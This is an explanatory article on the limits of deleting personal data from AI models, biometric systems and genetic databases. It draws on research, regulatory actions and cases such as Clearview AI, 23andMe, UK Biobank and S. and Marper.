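# Taking data back out of AI models: the limits of deletion and machine unlearning

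## What does it mean to take data back?

Machine unlearning is a field of computer science that tries to remove the influence of chosen data from an AI model already trained on them. People might want this after withdrawing from a research project. For example, UK Biobank, a British research database with the genetic and medical records of about half a million volunteers, lets them leave at any time. It emailed researchers to say that some volunteers in their datasets had left and wanted the use of their records to stop. One recipient, James Zou, a professor of biomedical data science at Stanford University, had already trained a model on the data, Pastis reported in *A.I.'s un-learning problem* (2023).

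Researchers routinely drop a few people from a data file, but not from a finished model. The email didn't explain how to do that. It asked only that the data "no longer be used", which a researcher could reasonably take to mean leaving those people out of the next analysis or no longer using the model. Zou's group reproduced the email at the start of *Making AI Forget You* (2019), by Ginart, Guan and colleagues, which formally defined deletion from a trained model.

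The right to erasure in European law lets people require an organisation to delete their personal data on any of six grounds, unless one of five exceptions applies. *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), by the EDPB, the board that coordinates Europe's privacy regulators, sets out these rules. According to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), it is still disputed whether the right extends to a model trained on the data.

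### Datasets, models and parameters

A dataset is a collection of records. Here, a record is the data about one person, such as a photograph, a file of genetic variants or a text. A model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a patient's measurements, into an output, such as a diagnosis. Its output depends on its parameters, the numbers inside it, which engineers also call weights. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models*, UK Biobank describes parameters as the variables a model learns during training, and asks researchers to return any they derive from its data.

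Training sets these numbers. The developer of a neural network, the kind of model behind face recognition and chatbots, usually starts with random values. A program runs some records through the model, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this with other records, often going through the whole dataset many times. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, more specialised dataset. A hospital might fine-tune a general image model on its own X-rays. Fine-tuning starts with the parameters from the earlier training, so the effects of the earlier records generally carry over.

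A record's influence is the difference between the model as trained and the model that would have resulted without that record. Suppose five patients have blood pressures of 120, 125, 130, 135 and 190, and the "model" is a single parameter, their average, which is 140. Without the patient at 190, the average would have been 127.5, so that patient's influence is 12.5. In this toy model, the influence is easy to undo, because anyone who knows the average, the number of patients and the removed patient's value can calculate the new parameter as (5 × 140 − 190) / 4 = 127.5.

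That subtraction has no simple counterpart in a neural network. Each training update depends on the current parameters, which earlier records helped to set. A record therefore alters the effect of the records that follow it, and its own contribution is spread across parameters that other people's records also shaped, so no parameter belongs to one person. This is why Bogen and colleagues insist that deleting information from a model is unlike deleting an entry from a database.

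### Five things that deletion can mean

Someone who asks an organisation to "delete my data" could be asking for any of the following:

1. an end to further collection and use of the data;
2. deletion of the stored record and its back-ups;
3. deletion or recall of the copies that others hold;
4. removal of the record's influence from models;
5. an end to outputs or inferences about the person.

A woman posts a photograph of her face on a photo-sharing site, and a research group copies it into a dataset for training face recognition models. Pictures can end up in training data this way, and precautions do not reliably prevent it. The creators of DataComp CommonPool, a huge collection of images and captions from the web, used a tool to blur faces. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), an audit of the dataset, estimated that the tool missed 102 million images of real human faces.

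The woman asks the group to stop. It can agree, collect nothing more from her page and leave her picture out of its next experiment, all while the file stays on its disk. (One of the withdrawal options that UK Biobank offers is narrower still: it ends new collection but lets researchers go on using the old data.)

If the group then deletes the file, back-ups may still exist, and organisations often handle these badly. In 2025, 32 European privacy regulators looked into how organisations carry out erasure, and 764 organisations answered their questions. The EDPB reports that half of the regulators that responded raised concerns about back-ups. Many organisations had no specific procedure for them, and some waited for a newer back-up to overwrite the old one.

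Deleting a dataset at its source doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. Microsoft removed MS-Celeb-1M, a dataset of about ten million pictures of some 100,000 people, from its website in June 2019. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (Dulhanty and Wong, 2020) describes how it remained available through file-sharing networks and derived datasets, and the study itself used a derived version. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) summarises research by Peng and colleagues, who found that published papers had used MS-Celeb-1M and two other retracted image datasets hundreds of times in the months after their retraction. *Beyond Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2025) lists sixteen real-face training datasets, ten of which are no longer available from their creators, but people frequently redistribute such datasets online.

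Unlike the makers of a public dataset, UK Biobank has agreements with the institutions that received its data, so it knows whom to ask. Its experience suggests that this helps only up to a point. Before 2024, researchers downloaded the data to their own systems. In April 2026, UK Biobank discovered de-identified participant data for sale in China, which its *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) calls a serious breach of its agreement with the research institutions involved. The Labour peer Lord Vallance said in a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *UK Biobank Data* (2026) that UK Biobank has since been contacting every institution to confirm that the downloaded data are gone, and will grant no further access without proof.

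Even if the recall succeeds and no copy of the photograph remains, a model trained on it still has the parameters that the photograph helped to set, because deleting a file does not change numbers already computed from it. A withdrawal procedure can easily miss this. For example, the steps in UK Biobank's *Participant withdrawals on UKB-RAP* cover files and databases on its research platform, but not trained models.

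That leaves outputs, for which face recognition is a useful example because it uses photographs in two ways. Pictures in the training set shape the model's parameters. To identify someone, the system compares a new picture with those in the gallery, the operator's collection of known faces. The woman could be in the training set without being in the gallery, or the reverse.

Dulhanty and Wong measured how much better a face recognition model recognises people who were in its training data. They tested ArcFace, a leading open-source model, on 1,000 people who were in its training data and 1,000 who were not, using 50 pictures of each person. The model had to find the right person in a gallery that included more than a million pictures of other people. Its top match was correct 79.71% of the time for people in the training data and 75.73% of the time for the rest. Most of the gap came from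 women, for whom the figures were 80.93% and 74.17%. Because the two groups were different people, some of the gap may reflect who they were rather than the training.

The lower number probably matters more to someone who wants her photograph back. The model correctly named people it had never trained on about three times in four. If an engineer removed every trace of the woman's photograph from the parameters, the system could very likely still identify her, as long as its gallery contained another picture of her. If the engineer instead deleted her from the gallery, this system could no longer name her, but her photograph would still influence the model.

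A face recogniser can even be trained entirely on artificial faces. Borsukiewicz and colleagues report that the best model trained this way was 95.67% accurate on standard tests, against 94.70% for one trained on CASIA-WebFace, a dataset of about half a million real pictures. But developers mostly train the programs that generate artificial faces on photographs of real people.

### The world in which the record was never there

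For a model, researchers usually take reversal to mean that the model should be as it would have been if the record had never been in the dataset. Ginart and colleagues define this formally. Let D be the dataset, A the training procedure, A(D) the resulting model and D₋ᵢ the dataset without record i. A deletion procedure R takes the dataset, the trained model and the index i of the record to delete, and produces a new model R(D, A(D), i). The procedure counts as deletion if, for every dataset and every record, this new model has the same probability distribution as A(D₋ᵢ), the model trained without the record.

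The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, for instance in the random starting values, so two runs on identical data can give quite different models. Zach Izzo, who worked with Zou on a later deletion method, told Stanford HAI that retraining can produce a completely different model even if nobody asks for deletion (*A New Approach to the Data-Deletion Conundrum*, 2021). Training without her could therefore have produced a range of models, some more likely than others, and the target is that range rather than a single "model without her". *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) still uses essentially the same definition.

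One reason to use this standard is that it fits the woman's complaint. She objects to the inclusion of her photograph, and the standard describes a model trained without it. The standard is also attainable in principle for any training procedure, since a developer can always delete the record from the dataset and train a new model on the rest. Researchers use this operation, called retraining from scratch, as the reference point for judging methods that need less computation.

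The alternatives seem worse. Destroying the whole model would end her photograph's influence, but it would also throw away what was built from thousands of other people's data, and Bogen and colleagues think this would probably be an extreme reading of one person's erasure request. Izzo raised the option of requiring only that nobody could identify the person from what is left. A developer could meet that test and still profit from her data, while a developer who never had her data could fail it if its model correctly predicted things about her from data about similar people.

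The standard is more limited than its name suggests. It applies only to the model and doesn't undo what people did with the old one, such as publishing papers or making decisions on its advice. It also leaves open what counts as the record. The woman may appear in the background of a stranger's holiday pictures, and retraining without her own photograph would not remove those. Bogen and colleagues point out that someone has to decide what the record includes before retraining means anything definite, and that the choice can be close to arbitrary.

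Meeting the standard does not guarantee privacy either. Ginart and colleagues observe that even a program that prints its entire dataset could satisfy their definition, because after a deletion it would print everyone else's data. Deletions can also affect people whose data remains. Cianfarani and Cohen imagine a man called Bob, who tries a new model, finds that it does not reproduce his personal information, and so decides not to ask for deletion. The company then processes other people's requests and publishes the updated model, which does reproduce Bob's information. This can happen even if the company carries out each deletion perfectly.

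Retraining is also expensive. Large models can take weeks to train, and Pastis notes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, reportedly put the cost of training GPT-4, its 2023 language model, at more than $100 million. A company is unlikely to spend that again for each withdrawal, though it could save up requests and retrain for many people at once. Researchers are therefore looking for cheaper ways to reach the same result. In October 2026 Cianfarani and Cohen concluded from these methods that erasure from a model is possible in principle, but judged them not yet suitable for large-scale deployment.

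### Removal and suppression

The term "unlearning" covers both removal, which takes the influence of data out of a model's parameters, and suppression, which only keeps certain content out of its outputs. A developer can suppress content with a filter that checks each answer before the user sees it, with standing instructions to the model, or with extra training that steers it away from a subject. Extra training is easy to mistake for removal because it changes the parameters. But Bogen and colleagues stress that such methods make unwanted outputs less likely without guaranteeing that the original data have stopped influencing the model.

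Removing data from a model and filtering its output cannot substitute for each other. Suppose a chatbot developer deletes every document containing a certain man's phone number and retrains from scratch. The new model still learns the format of phone numbers, and it could produce his by combining digits in that format. A filter is the more direct remedy if he only wants the chatbot not to give out his number. But if he objects to a company making money from a model built partly on his messages, a filter does not address his objection.

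Suppression can even require the operator to keep the data. Bogen and colleagues note that a filter against pictures of Spiderman must be able to recognise him, which probably means it was trained on such pictures. Similarly, the developer may have to keep the man's phone number on a list to block it, and a face recognition service that promises never to name a particular woman needs some description of her face so that it can skip her.

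## Why can a face or fingerprint record not be revoked like a password?

A face recognition service usually stores a face as a biometric template, a list of numbers that software computes from a face, fingerprint or iris and uses for matching. A leaked template can be worse than a leaked password, even though it looks meaningless to a human reader. A website can cancel a password and accept a different one because passwords are arbitrary, but a face recogniser has to go on accepting the same face.

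### From picture to match

A face recognition program first finds the face in a picture, then crops and straightens it. A neural network turns the result into a template, typically a list of several hundred numbers. Developers train the network to produce similar templates for pictures of the same person and dissimilar ones for pictures of different people. The program then scores how similar the new template is to a stored one and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. Fingerprint systems work in much the same way, although their templates usually record where the ridges end or fork.

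A common score is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two templates point in the same direction. For templates a and b, it is (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖). This multiplies the templates number by number, adds the results, and divides by the product of the templates' lengths. For example, if templates had only two numbers, a woman's stored template might be (3, 4) and a new picture of her might give (4, 3). The score would be (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A stranger whose template is (4, −3) would score 0. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would accept the woman and reject the stranger.

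Two pictures of the same person differ in lighting, angle and age, so the operator has to set a threshold for how similar they must be to count as a match. A higher threshold lets in fewer strangers but turns away more of the right people. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026), a study of how much image models reveal about identity, chose thresholds at which these two errors were about equally common: 0.1051 for ArcFace and 0.1111 for AdaFace, another face recogniser. A score of 0.1051 means an angle of about 84 degrees between two templates. When templates have hundreds of numbers, those of unrelated people mostly lie very close to 90 degrees apart, so even a small departure from that is informative.

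### What a thief can do with a template

Suppose a thief has a face template and access to the network that made it. The thief can run photographs from the web through the same network and look for a match, which may reveal the victim's name. This search will work about as well next year, because the victim's face will be much the same.

The thief can also try to turn the template back into a picture, which researchers call template inversion. According to *LBFTI* (2026), the thief needs the stolen template and must be able to submit pictures to the recognition system and read back their templates, but doesn't need to know how the network works inside. The thief uses a large collection of pictures and their templates to train a second network, the inverter, to turn templates into pictures, and then gives it the stolen template. The aim is a picture that the system accepts as the victim.

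A strange-looking picture might pass that test by exploiting quirks of one network. *From Measurement to Mitigation* therefore used a different face recogniser to compare each reconstruction with the victim's real picture. A reconstruction succeeded if it reached the thresholds above, so it only had to get part of the face right. Those thresholds are lenient. A bank that wanted fewer false matches would set a higher threshold, and some reconstructions that pass at 0.1051 would probably fail.

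The idea of restoring face images from recognition templates is more than two decades old. *GMoE-FTI* (2026), another inversion method, cites an early paper by Adler, "Sample images can be independently restored from face recognition templates". It also cites more recent attacks that use three-dimensional reconstructions of the face against recognition systems.

### Making a template replaceable

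Engineers have tried to give templates some of the advantages of passwords. *Accuracy Limits as a Barrier to Biometric System Security* (2024) lists the main requirements of the international standard for this, ISO/IEC 24745. Irreversibility means nobody can feasibly work back from the stored template to the original biometric data. Unlinkability means nobody can tell whether templates in two different systems belong to the same person. Renewability, also called revocability, means the operator can cancel a compromised template and make a new one from the same face. *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* (2026) compares this to resetting a password. The protected system should also recognise people as accurately as an unprotected one.

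Hashing a face or fingerprint template doesn't make it revocable. A hash function turns an input into a string from which the input is hard to recover, and websites store passwords this way. But the same input always gives the same hash. *Accuracy Limits as a Barrier to Biometric System Security* gives the example of a hashed social security number, which is hard to reverse but impossible to revoke because the number itself stays the same.

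Cancelable biometrics combines the biometric data with a secret key before storing the result, so a new key gives a new template. *BioDeepHash* (2024) describes a simple version. Suppose a bank's network turns the woman's face into the code 10110010, and the bank's key is 01101100. The system compares the two digit by digit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match, which gives 11011110. It stores only a hash of that string. When she returns, the system scans her face, repeats the calculation and checks that the hashes match.

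This works only if her face gives exactly the same code each time, since changing one digit would completely change the hash. The network therefore has to absorb all the variation between pictures of her. (A real code would also need to be much longer, because eight digits allow only 256 possibilities and a thief could try them all.)

If a thief steals the stored hash, the bank withdraws it, picks a new key, 11000101, and scans her face again. The combined string is now 01110111, and the bank stores its hash. The stolen hash no longer matches anything at the bank. A shop that uses a third key would hold a different hash, which makes it hard to tell that the bank and the shop have the same customer.

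The code for her face, however, was 10110010 both before and after. Someone who has her original photograph can still get that code from the network. If the photograph also fools the bank's camera, the system will apply the new key to it just as it would to her real face. Someone who has a copy of the raw code, perhaps from before the bank introduced protection, can calculate the new protected template after learning the new key. They can also match the raw code directly against any other system that stores the same codes unprotected. Revocation replaces the bank's protected template but does not affect earlier copies of the photograph or the raw code.

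Even a well-protected system reveals some information each time it accepts or rejects someone. *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (2026) describes an attack that uses only these decisions to reconstruct the template and then the face. The paper applies the attack to templates under fully homomorphic encryption, which it considers the strongest protection available because it lets a computer compare data without decrypting them. The experiments used a standard collection of 13,233 pictures of 5,749 people and tested the reconstructed faces on other systems, including ones with a different photograph of the victim and a different network.

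*How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* finds that its results apply to any protection that preserves recognition accuracy. This makes sense because a system that recognises people correctly must give answers that depend on their faces. An operator can make such attacks harder by limiting the number of attempts, which reduces the leak but does not remove it.

### The stolen fingerprints of 5.6 million people

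In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal government's workforce, was dealing with the theft of background investigation records on 21.5 million people. That September it put the number whose fingerprints were stolen at about 5.6 million, up from its earlier estimate of about 1.1 million, according to *Statement by OPM Press Secretary Sam Schumach on Background Investigations Incident* (2015). Officials had found more fingerprint data in archived records that they had not analysed before.

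OPM offered everyone affected free protection against identity theft and fraud. This can help when someone opens a bank account in a victim's name, but it can't replace a fingerprint. Federal experts thought at the time that the ability to misuse the fingerprints was limited, but Schumach said this could change as technology evolved. OPM promised to tell the victims if it did, but had no way to cancel the stolen fingerprints.

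### Destroying records before they leak

Because a fingerprint can't be revoked, it makes sense to keep fewer of them. Since 2008, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act has required private organisations to publish a retention schedule and guidelines for permanently destroying biometric data (Illinois General Assembly, *740 ILCS 14/15*). They must destroy the data when the original purpose is satisfied or within three years of the person's last interaction with the organisation, whichever comes first, unless there is a valid warrant or subpoena.

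For example, a warehouse that uses fingerprints to record working hours no longer needs an employee's print once that person leaves. A shop that still has a use for a customer's face template would have to destroy it within three years of the customer's last visit.

People can sue under the Act, but a 2024 amendment limits each person to one recovery, whereas plaintiffs could previously seek damages for every scan. In April 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that the limit also applies to cases that were pending when the amendment passed, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026).

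### Clearview AI and the face that comes back

The Illinois rule is written for people who have dealings with whoever holds their data. Most people in the database of Clearview AI, an American company that sells a search engine for faces, have never dealt with the company. Clearview copies photographs from public websites and computes a template, which it calls a facial vector, from each face. A customer submits a picture of an unknown person and gets back other pictures of that person, with links to where they appeared. National Law Review's *First BIPA litigation class members receive equity Clearview AI* put the database at more than 60 billion facial images in 2025.

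Deletion from such a database may not last. If Clearview erases a woman's pictures and templates but keeps scraping, it can collect her pictures again from the same page or find new ones in a friend's album. Deleting only the template achieves even less. In 2021 the privacy regulator in Hamburg told Clearview to delete the "hash value" of a complainant's face, meaning the numbers computed from it. The privacy campaign group noyb objected in *Clearview AI deemed illegal in the EU, but only partial deletion ordered* that the decision did not cover his pictures. This was a good objection, because anyone with a picture and the network can compute the numbers again.

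The ACLU's *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies With Groundbreaking Illinois Biometric* explains that, under a 2022 settlement, Illinois residents can instead upload a photograph and fill in a form to block their faceprints from Clearview's search results. To maintain the block, Clearview has to keep a template of the person's face to compare with newly scraped pictures. People therefore have to choose between having their data deleted, which the next scrape may reverse, and letting Clearview keep it so that the block works. Clearview AI's privacy policy described the Illinois arrangement as opting out of "appearing in Clearview search results", which means the data is hidden rather than removed.

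Even asking for deletion can mean handing over more data. In *Here's the file Clearview AI has been keeping on me*, a journalist describes asking the company for a copy of any data it held and asking it to delete that data. Clearview asked for a clear photograph and a government identity document. It said it could search only by image and needed the journalist's name for its record of removal requests.

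Clearview also tried to avoid collecting some people's data in the first place. According to an order by OIPC BC, British Columbia's privacy regulator, the company described a "geofence" around Illinois. Clearview would not compute templates from images whose metadata pointed to the state, or from web addresses containing words such as "Chicago". This filter depends on where pictures seem to come from, so it could easily miss a Chicago resident whom a friend photographed in Florida.

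Clearview was still in business in 2026. Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*, reported that the US Bureau of Indian Affairs had the system running months before it sought six accounts for missing-person investigations. In July, a federal appeals court threw out a class-action settlement that would have given people in the database a payment equivalent to a 23% stake in the company, because nobody had separately represented the people due to receive the smallest shares. Judge Hamilton (2026), in *In re Clearview AI*, saw nothing inherently wrong with the settlement's lack of new limits on Clearview's activities, and thought the company was unlikely to agree to give up its business model in a settlement.

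Britain's regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the regulator had no jurisdiction, but a higher tribunal largely reversed that ruling in October 2025. On 19 October 2026, more than four years after the notice, the Court of Appeal opened a three-day hearing on whether the regulator had the power to issue it, according to Rijo's *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (2026).

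Clearview has warned that a data deletion order could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026). The design of its database may be part of the difficulty. If Clearview can find people only by their faces, it has no easy way to pick out everyone who lives in Britain.

### Facebook deletes the templates and keeps the software

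Facebook had more control over its data than the victims of theft or scraping. In November 2021 it announced that it would shut down the system that recognised users in photographs and videos. Its vice president of artificial intelligence, Pesenti (2021), wrote in *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition* that it would delete more than a billion people's templates. He cited growing concern in society and the lack of clear rules from regulators. According to JURIST's *Facebook shuts down facial recognition program following $650M settlement* (2021), the announcement followed a $650 million settlement, and the templates belonged to more than a third of Facebook's users.

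The deletion still helped those users, because a future thief could not steal templates that no longer existed. But JURIST also reported that the company intended to keep DeepFace, its recognition software. Users' photographs stayed on the site too, so Facebook could compute new templates. The lasting protection came from its decision not to do so, and from the legal risk of reversing that decision. Deleting templates also leaves the trained DeepFace model unchanged, which is why regulators have sometimes ordered companies to destroy face recognition models along with the data.

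## Why does deleting a genetic record leave so much behind?

A stolen genetic record, like a stolen face template, describes something the person can't change. The genetic record is harder to delete completely than the template, because a testing company or research project turns a single saliva or blood sample into several kinds of data, often held in different places, and the person's relatives carry much of the same DNA.

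### The sample, the file, the results and the copies

Suppose a woman sends a tube of saliva to a DNA-testing company. A laboratory reads her DNA at several hundred thousand positions where people commonly differ, called single nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs). Most SNPs come in two versions, labelled A and B. She has two copies of her DNA, one from each parent, so her result at each of these SNPs is AA, AB or BB. The list of her results is her genotype file.

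The company uses the file to estimate her risk of various diseases and find other customers who seem related to her. If she agrees to take part in research, her data may also go into published statistics, and outside researchers may receive a copy of the file.

The sample can reveal the most. Anyone who has it can make the file again, or read parts of the person's DNA that the first test skipped. Deleting only the file is like deleting a face template and keeping the photograph. The sample contains all of a person's DNA, while the profile that the British police store consists of 20 numbers and a marker for sex, which the Home Office's *National DNA Database Strategy Board Annual Report 2012-13* (2013) describes as a tiny fraction of that DNA.

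A full deletion request normally covers the sample and file that the organisation holds, and the results in the woman's account. It doesn't change published statistics or erase a list of matches that a cousin has saved. It reaches outside researchers only if the organisation knows who has copies and can make them delete those copies.

### What relatives reveal

A child gets half of its DNA from each parent. For other relatives, the expected share halves with each parent-to-child link that connects them through a common ancestor. If they have more than one common ancestor, the shares through each are added together.

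| Relationship | Calculation | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Parent and child | 1/2 | 50% |
| Full siblings | 2 × (1/2)² | 50% |
| First cousins | 2 × (1/2)⁴ | 12.5% |
| Third cousins | 2 × (1/2)⁸ | 0.8% |

These figures count only DNA inherited from the same recent ancestors, because any two people's DNA is almost identical. The share is fixed for a parent and child but varies for the other relatives, because each parent passes on a random half of their DNA.

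Suppose the woman deletes her file but her brother keeps his. At one SNP he is AA, and 90% of the copies in the population are A. From each parent, she had a 50% chance of inheriting the same copy as her brother, which is A. If she inherited the other copy, it has a 90% chance of being A. Each of her copies is therefore A with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, and the probability that she is also AA is 0.95² ≈ 0.90. Without her brother's file, the best estimate would have been 0.9² = 0.81.

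In *My sister's keeper?*, Cassa, Schmidt and colleagues (2008) inferred people's genotypes from a sibling's with 91.9% accuracy at about 450,000 SNPs. They chose SNPs where the tested sibling had two copies of the common version and the rarer version made up at most 20% of copies in the population. Part of that accuracy comes from the choice of SNPs, since guessing the common version would often be right for a stranger too. Rare variants can be more revealing. If a man inherited one copy of a rare disease variant from a parent, his sister has about a 50% chance of carrying it, while a stranger's chance might be one in several thousand.

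Stanford Law School's *Why AI Cannot Forget Genomic Data* asks whose right should prevail when one sibling agrees to share data and the other wants it deleted. If the woman had a veto, her brother would need her permission to use his own DNA, and their cousins could claim the same power over both of them. Letting each person delete only their own record avoids this, but her brother's record would still reveal genetic information about her.

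Police already use these family links. When DNA from a crime scene matches nobody on the British database, they can search the database for possible close relatives of the offender. The Home Office counted 33 such searches in 2012–13. Since 2003, the method had led police to a suspect in 54 serious crimes, resulting in 38 convictions.

### Finding a name through distant cousins

*Attacks on genetic privacy via uploads to genealogical databases* explains that genealogy websites can detect much more distant relatives than police databases can because they compare hundreds of thousands of SNPs. In 2018, Yaniv Erlich and colleagues used the DNA of 1.28 million customers of a consumer testing company to estimate how often a search would find a relative. For people of European descent, who made up most of the database, they projected that about 60% of searches would find a third cousin or closer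 relative.

*Assessing Privacy Vulnerabilities in Genetic Data Sets* describes how researchers also tried to identify a real research participant from her anonymous genetic data. They compared the data with GEDmatch, a website where people upload their genotype files to look for relatives. Matches with her relatives led the researchers to her surname, so she didn't need to be on the site herself.

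The same review cites an estimate that a database covering only 2% of a population would contain a third cousin of nearly everyone in it. As a rough illustration, suppose someone has 200 third cousins, each with a 2% chance of being in the database. The chance that none of them is there is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%. The searcher still needs family trees, ages and places to get from the cousin to the right person.

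This matters for deletion because research projects usually share data without names. If a researcher keeps a nameless copy of the woman's file after she withdraws, someone with access to it might still identify her through cousins she has never met. The danger may be small in practice. UK Biobank knows of no case in 14 years in which someone identified a participant from its data without the participant's cooperation, though it might not hear of a successful attempt. *Opportunities and Challenges in Interpreting and Sharing Personal Genomes* summarises a talk in which Erlich advised researchers not to make unrealistic promises of privacy.

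### Detecting one person in pooled statistics

Genetic studies often publish how common each version of a SNP was among their participants. *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) showed that these pooled figures can reveal who took part, which geneticists had assumed was impossible.

Their test needs the person's own genotype and the frequencies in a reference population of similar ancestry. For SNP j, let Yⱼ be the share of the person's two copies that are A (0, 0.5 or 1), Mⱼ the share in the study's pool, and Pⱼ the share in the reference population. The test calculates

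Dⱼ = |Yⱼ − Pⱼ| − |Yⱼ − Mⱼ|,

which is positive when the person is closer to the pool than to the reference population. For example, if the woman is AA, the reference share is 0.30 and the study's share is 0.32, then D = 0.70 − 0.68 = 0.02.

On its own, this is almost worthless as evidence. The two shares would differ a little by chance anyway, and one woman among 1,000 participants moves the pool's share by less than 0.001. The test therefore combines all s SNPs:

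T = mean(D) / (SD(D) / √s).

If she was not in the pool, T should be close to zero. With 500,000 SNPs, √s is about 707, so even a tiny average shift in her direction can stand out. (Neighbouring SNPs tend to be inherited together, which makes the real gain smaller.)

Homer and colleagues tested whether they could detect one person's DNA in physical mixtures of DNA from between two and more than 200 people. They could, even when it made up less than 0.1% of the mixture. Detection may be easier with published statistics, because they don't have the measurement noise from mixing DNA in a tube.

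An attacker learns that the woman took part, which is sensitive if everyone in the group had the same disease. The attacker must already have her genotype, but later methods relax this requirement. The algorithms in *Haplotype-based membership inference from summary genomic data* use pooled statistics to reconstruct rare stretches of 50 or more SNPs without the target's genome. One such stretch is almost enough to identify a participant or a close relative.

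The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, reacted quickly. In 2008 they took pooled results off their open websites and made researchers apply for access, but they could not recall tables that people had already downloaded. In 2018 the NIH returned to open access for most studies, with exceptions for sensitive ones.

Correcting a published table after a withdrawal could even reveal more about the person who withdrew. Suppose a study of 1,000 people reports a share of 0.32 for version A, then publishes a corrected share for the remaining 999 after the woman withdraws. Anyone with both exact figures can work out her genotype at that SNP by multiplying each share by its number of participants and subtracting one result from the other.

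### 23andMe changes hands

23andMe, an American company that sold ancestry and health tests by post, ran into most of these problems at once. A 2023 data breach exposed genetic and other personal information about 6.9 million customers, according to Reuters' *California settles 23andMe data breach claims for US$6M* (2026). The attackers logged in to only about 14,000 accounts, using passwords that customers had reused from other sites. They collected most of the rest through a feature that shows customers their genetic relatives.

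23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, and its customers' data became an asset it could sell. That June, Joseph Selsavage, the interim chief executive, told a congressional committee that 1.9 million customers, about 15% of the total, had asked for their data to be deleted.

Deleting a 23andMe account removed the customer's reports, and the company would discard any stored saliva. But under its privacy statement, the company and its laboratory would keep the customer's genetic information, date of birth and sex to comply with rules for clinical laboratories.

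23andMe also would not undo research that had already used the data. Most customers had agreed to take part in research, and in 2018 the drug company GSK invested $300 million in 23andMe as part of a partnership to look for new medicines. Customers who withdrew could keep their data out of future studies, but not out of the findings GSK already had.

The buyer was the TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit created by 23andMe's founder, Anne Wojcicki. *23andMe successor settles with California for $6 million over cybersecurity failings* (Smalley, 2026) reports that it acquired both the saliva samples and the genetic data. The bankruptcy court approved the $305 million sale in June 2025. TTAM promised to follow the existing privacy policies and keep honouring deletion requests. This protected customers who requested deletion, but everyone else's data passed to the new owner.

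The arguments in 2026 were mostly about money for the 23andMe data breach. A court approved a $46.75 million settlement with claimants, and a week later more than 40 states announced that they would share another $18 million, according to Law360's *States Will Get $18M From 23andMe Ch. 11 For Data Breach*. California had sued separately. In July a bankruptcy judge ruled that the state could not seek damages from Chrome Holding, formerly 23andMe, but could pursue other remedies (Stempel, 2026, *California cannot seek damages from 23andMe successor over 2023 data breach*).

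California then settled for $6 million in October, subject to the court's approval. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures $6 Million Settlement in 23andMe Litigation* (2026) stresses that customers keep the right to ask for deletion and to have their samples destroyed. Neither right helps with the information stolen in 2023.

### What UK Biobank promises people who leave

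UK Biobank offers its volunteers three ways to withdraw:

- "No further contact" stops letters and emails. UK Biobank keeps the person's data and samples, and goes on collecting information from their health records.
- "No further access" also stops the collection of new information, but researchers can still use what the person has already provided.
- "No further use" means that UK Biobank destroys the person's information and samples so that researchers can no longer get them.

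None of the three descriptions mentions analyses that researchers have already finished. But Our Future Health, another large British health study, says on its page *How can I leave the programme?* that full withdrawal will not remove people from past research, and that the study keeps some data for purposes such as auditing.

About 2,000 of UK Biobank's 500,000 volunteers had withdrawn completely by spring 2026. That April, participants' data was found for sale in China, and within a month another 276 people asked to withdraw. By 22 May, 158 of them had confirmed, most choosing "no further use".

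UK Biobank can destroy what is in its own freezers and databases. It once relied on messages like the one that reached Zou, but it now has more control over its online research platform. Under UK Biobank's rules from April 2026, the company that runs the platform can block a project's access to files that include a withdrawn participant's data until the researchers complete an update.

According to UK Biobank, about 1,500 institutions were allowed to download data before the rules changed in 2024. By June 2026, about 700 institutions whose agreements had expired had not confirmed that they had deleted their copies. Many may have deleted the data without saying so, but UK Biobank can't tell which. Researchers have also accidentally published participants' data on public websites such as GitHub while sharing their analysis code, and anyone could have copied the data from there. When a volunteer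 chooses "no further use", UK Biobank can therefore give a much stronger assurance about their sample than about their data.

### Britain destroys 7.75 million police samples

The largest of these deletions began with two people who wanted the police to delete their DNA records. Police arrested one of them, known as S., for attempted robbery when he was 11, and a court later acquitted him. The other, Michael Marper, had faced a harassment charge that prosecutors dropped. British courts refused to order the records deleted.

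In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that keeping unconvicted people's fingerprints, samples and profiles indefinitely violated their right to private life. According to Skinner and Wienroth's *Was this an ending?* (2019), the court considered the samples particularly intrusive because they contained health information.

Parliament changed the law for England and Wales in 2012 and went further than the judgment required. The new law required police to destroy nearly all samples once a laboratory had made a profile, even if the person was convicted, and to delete most profiles of people without convictions.

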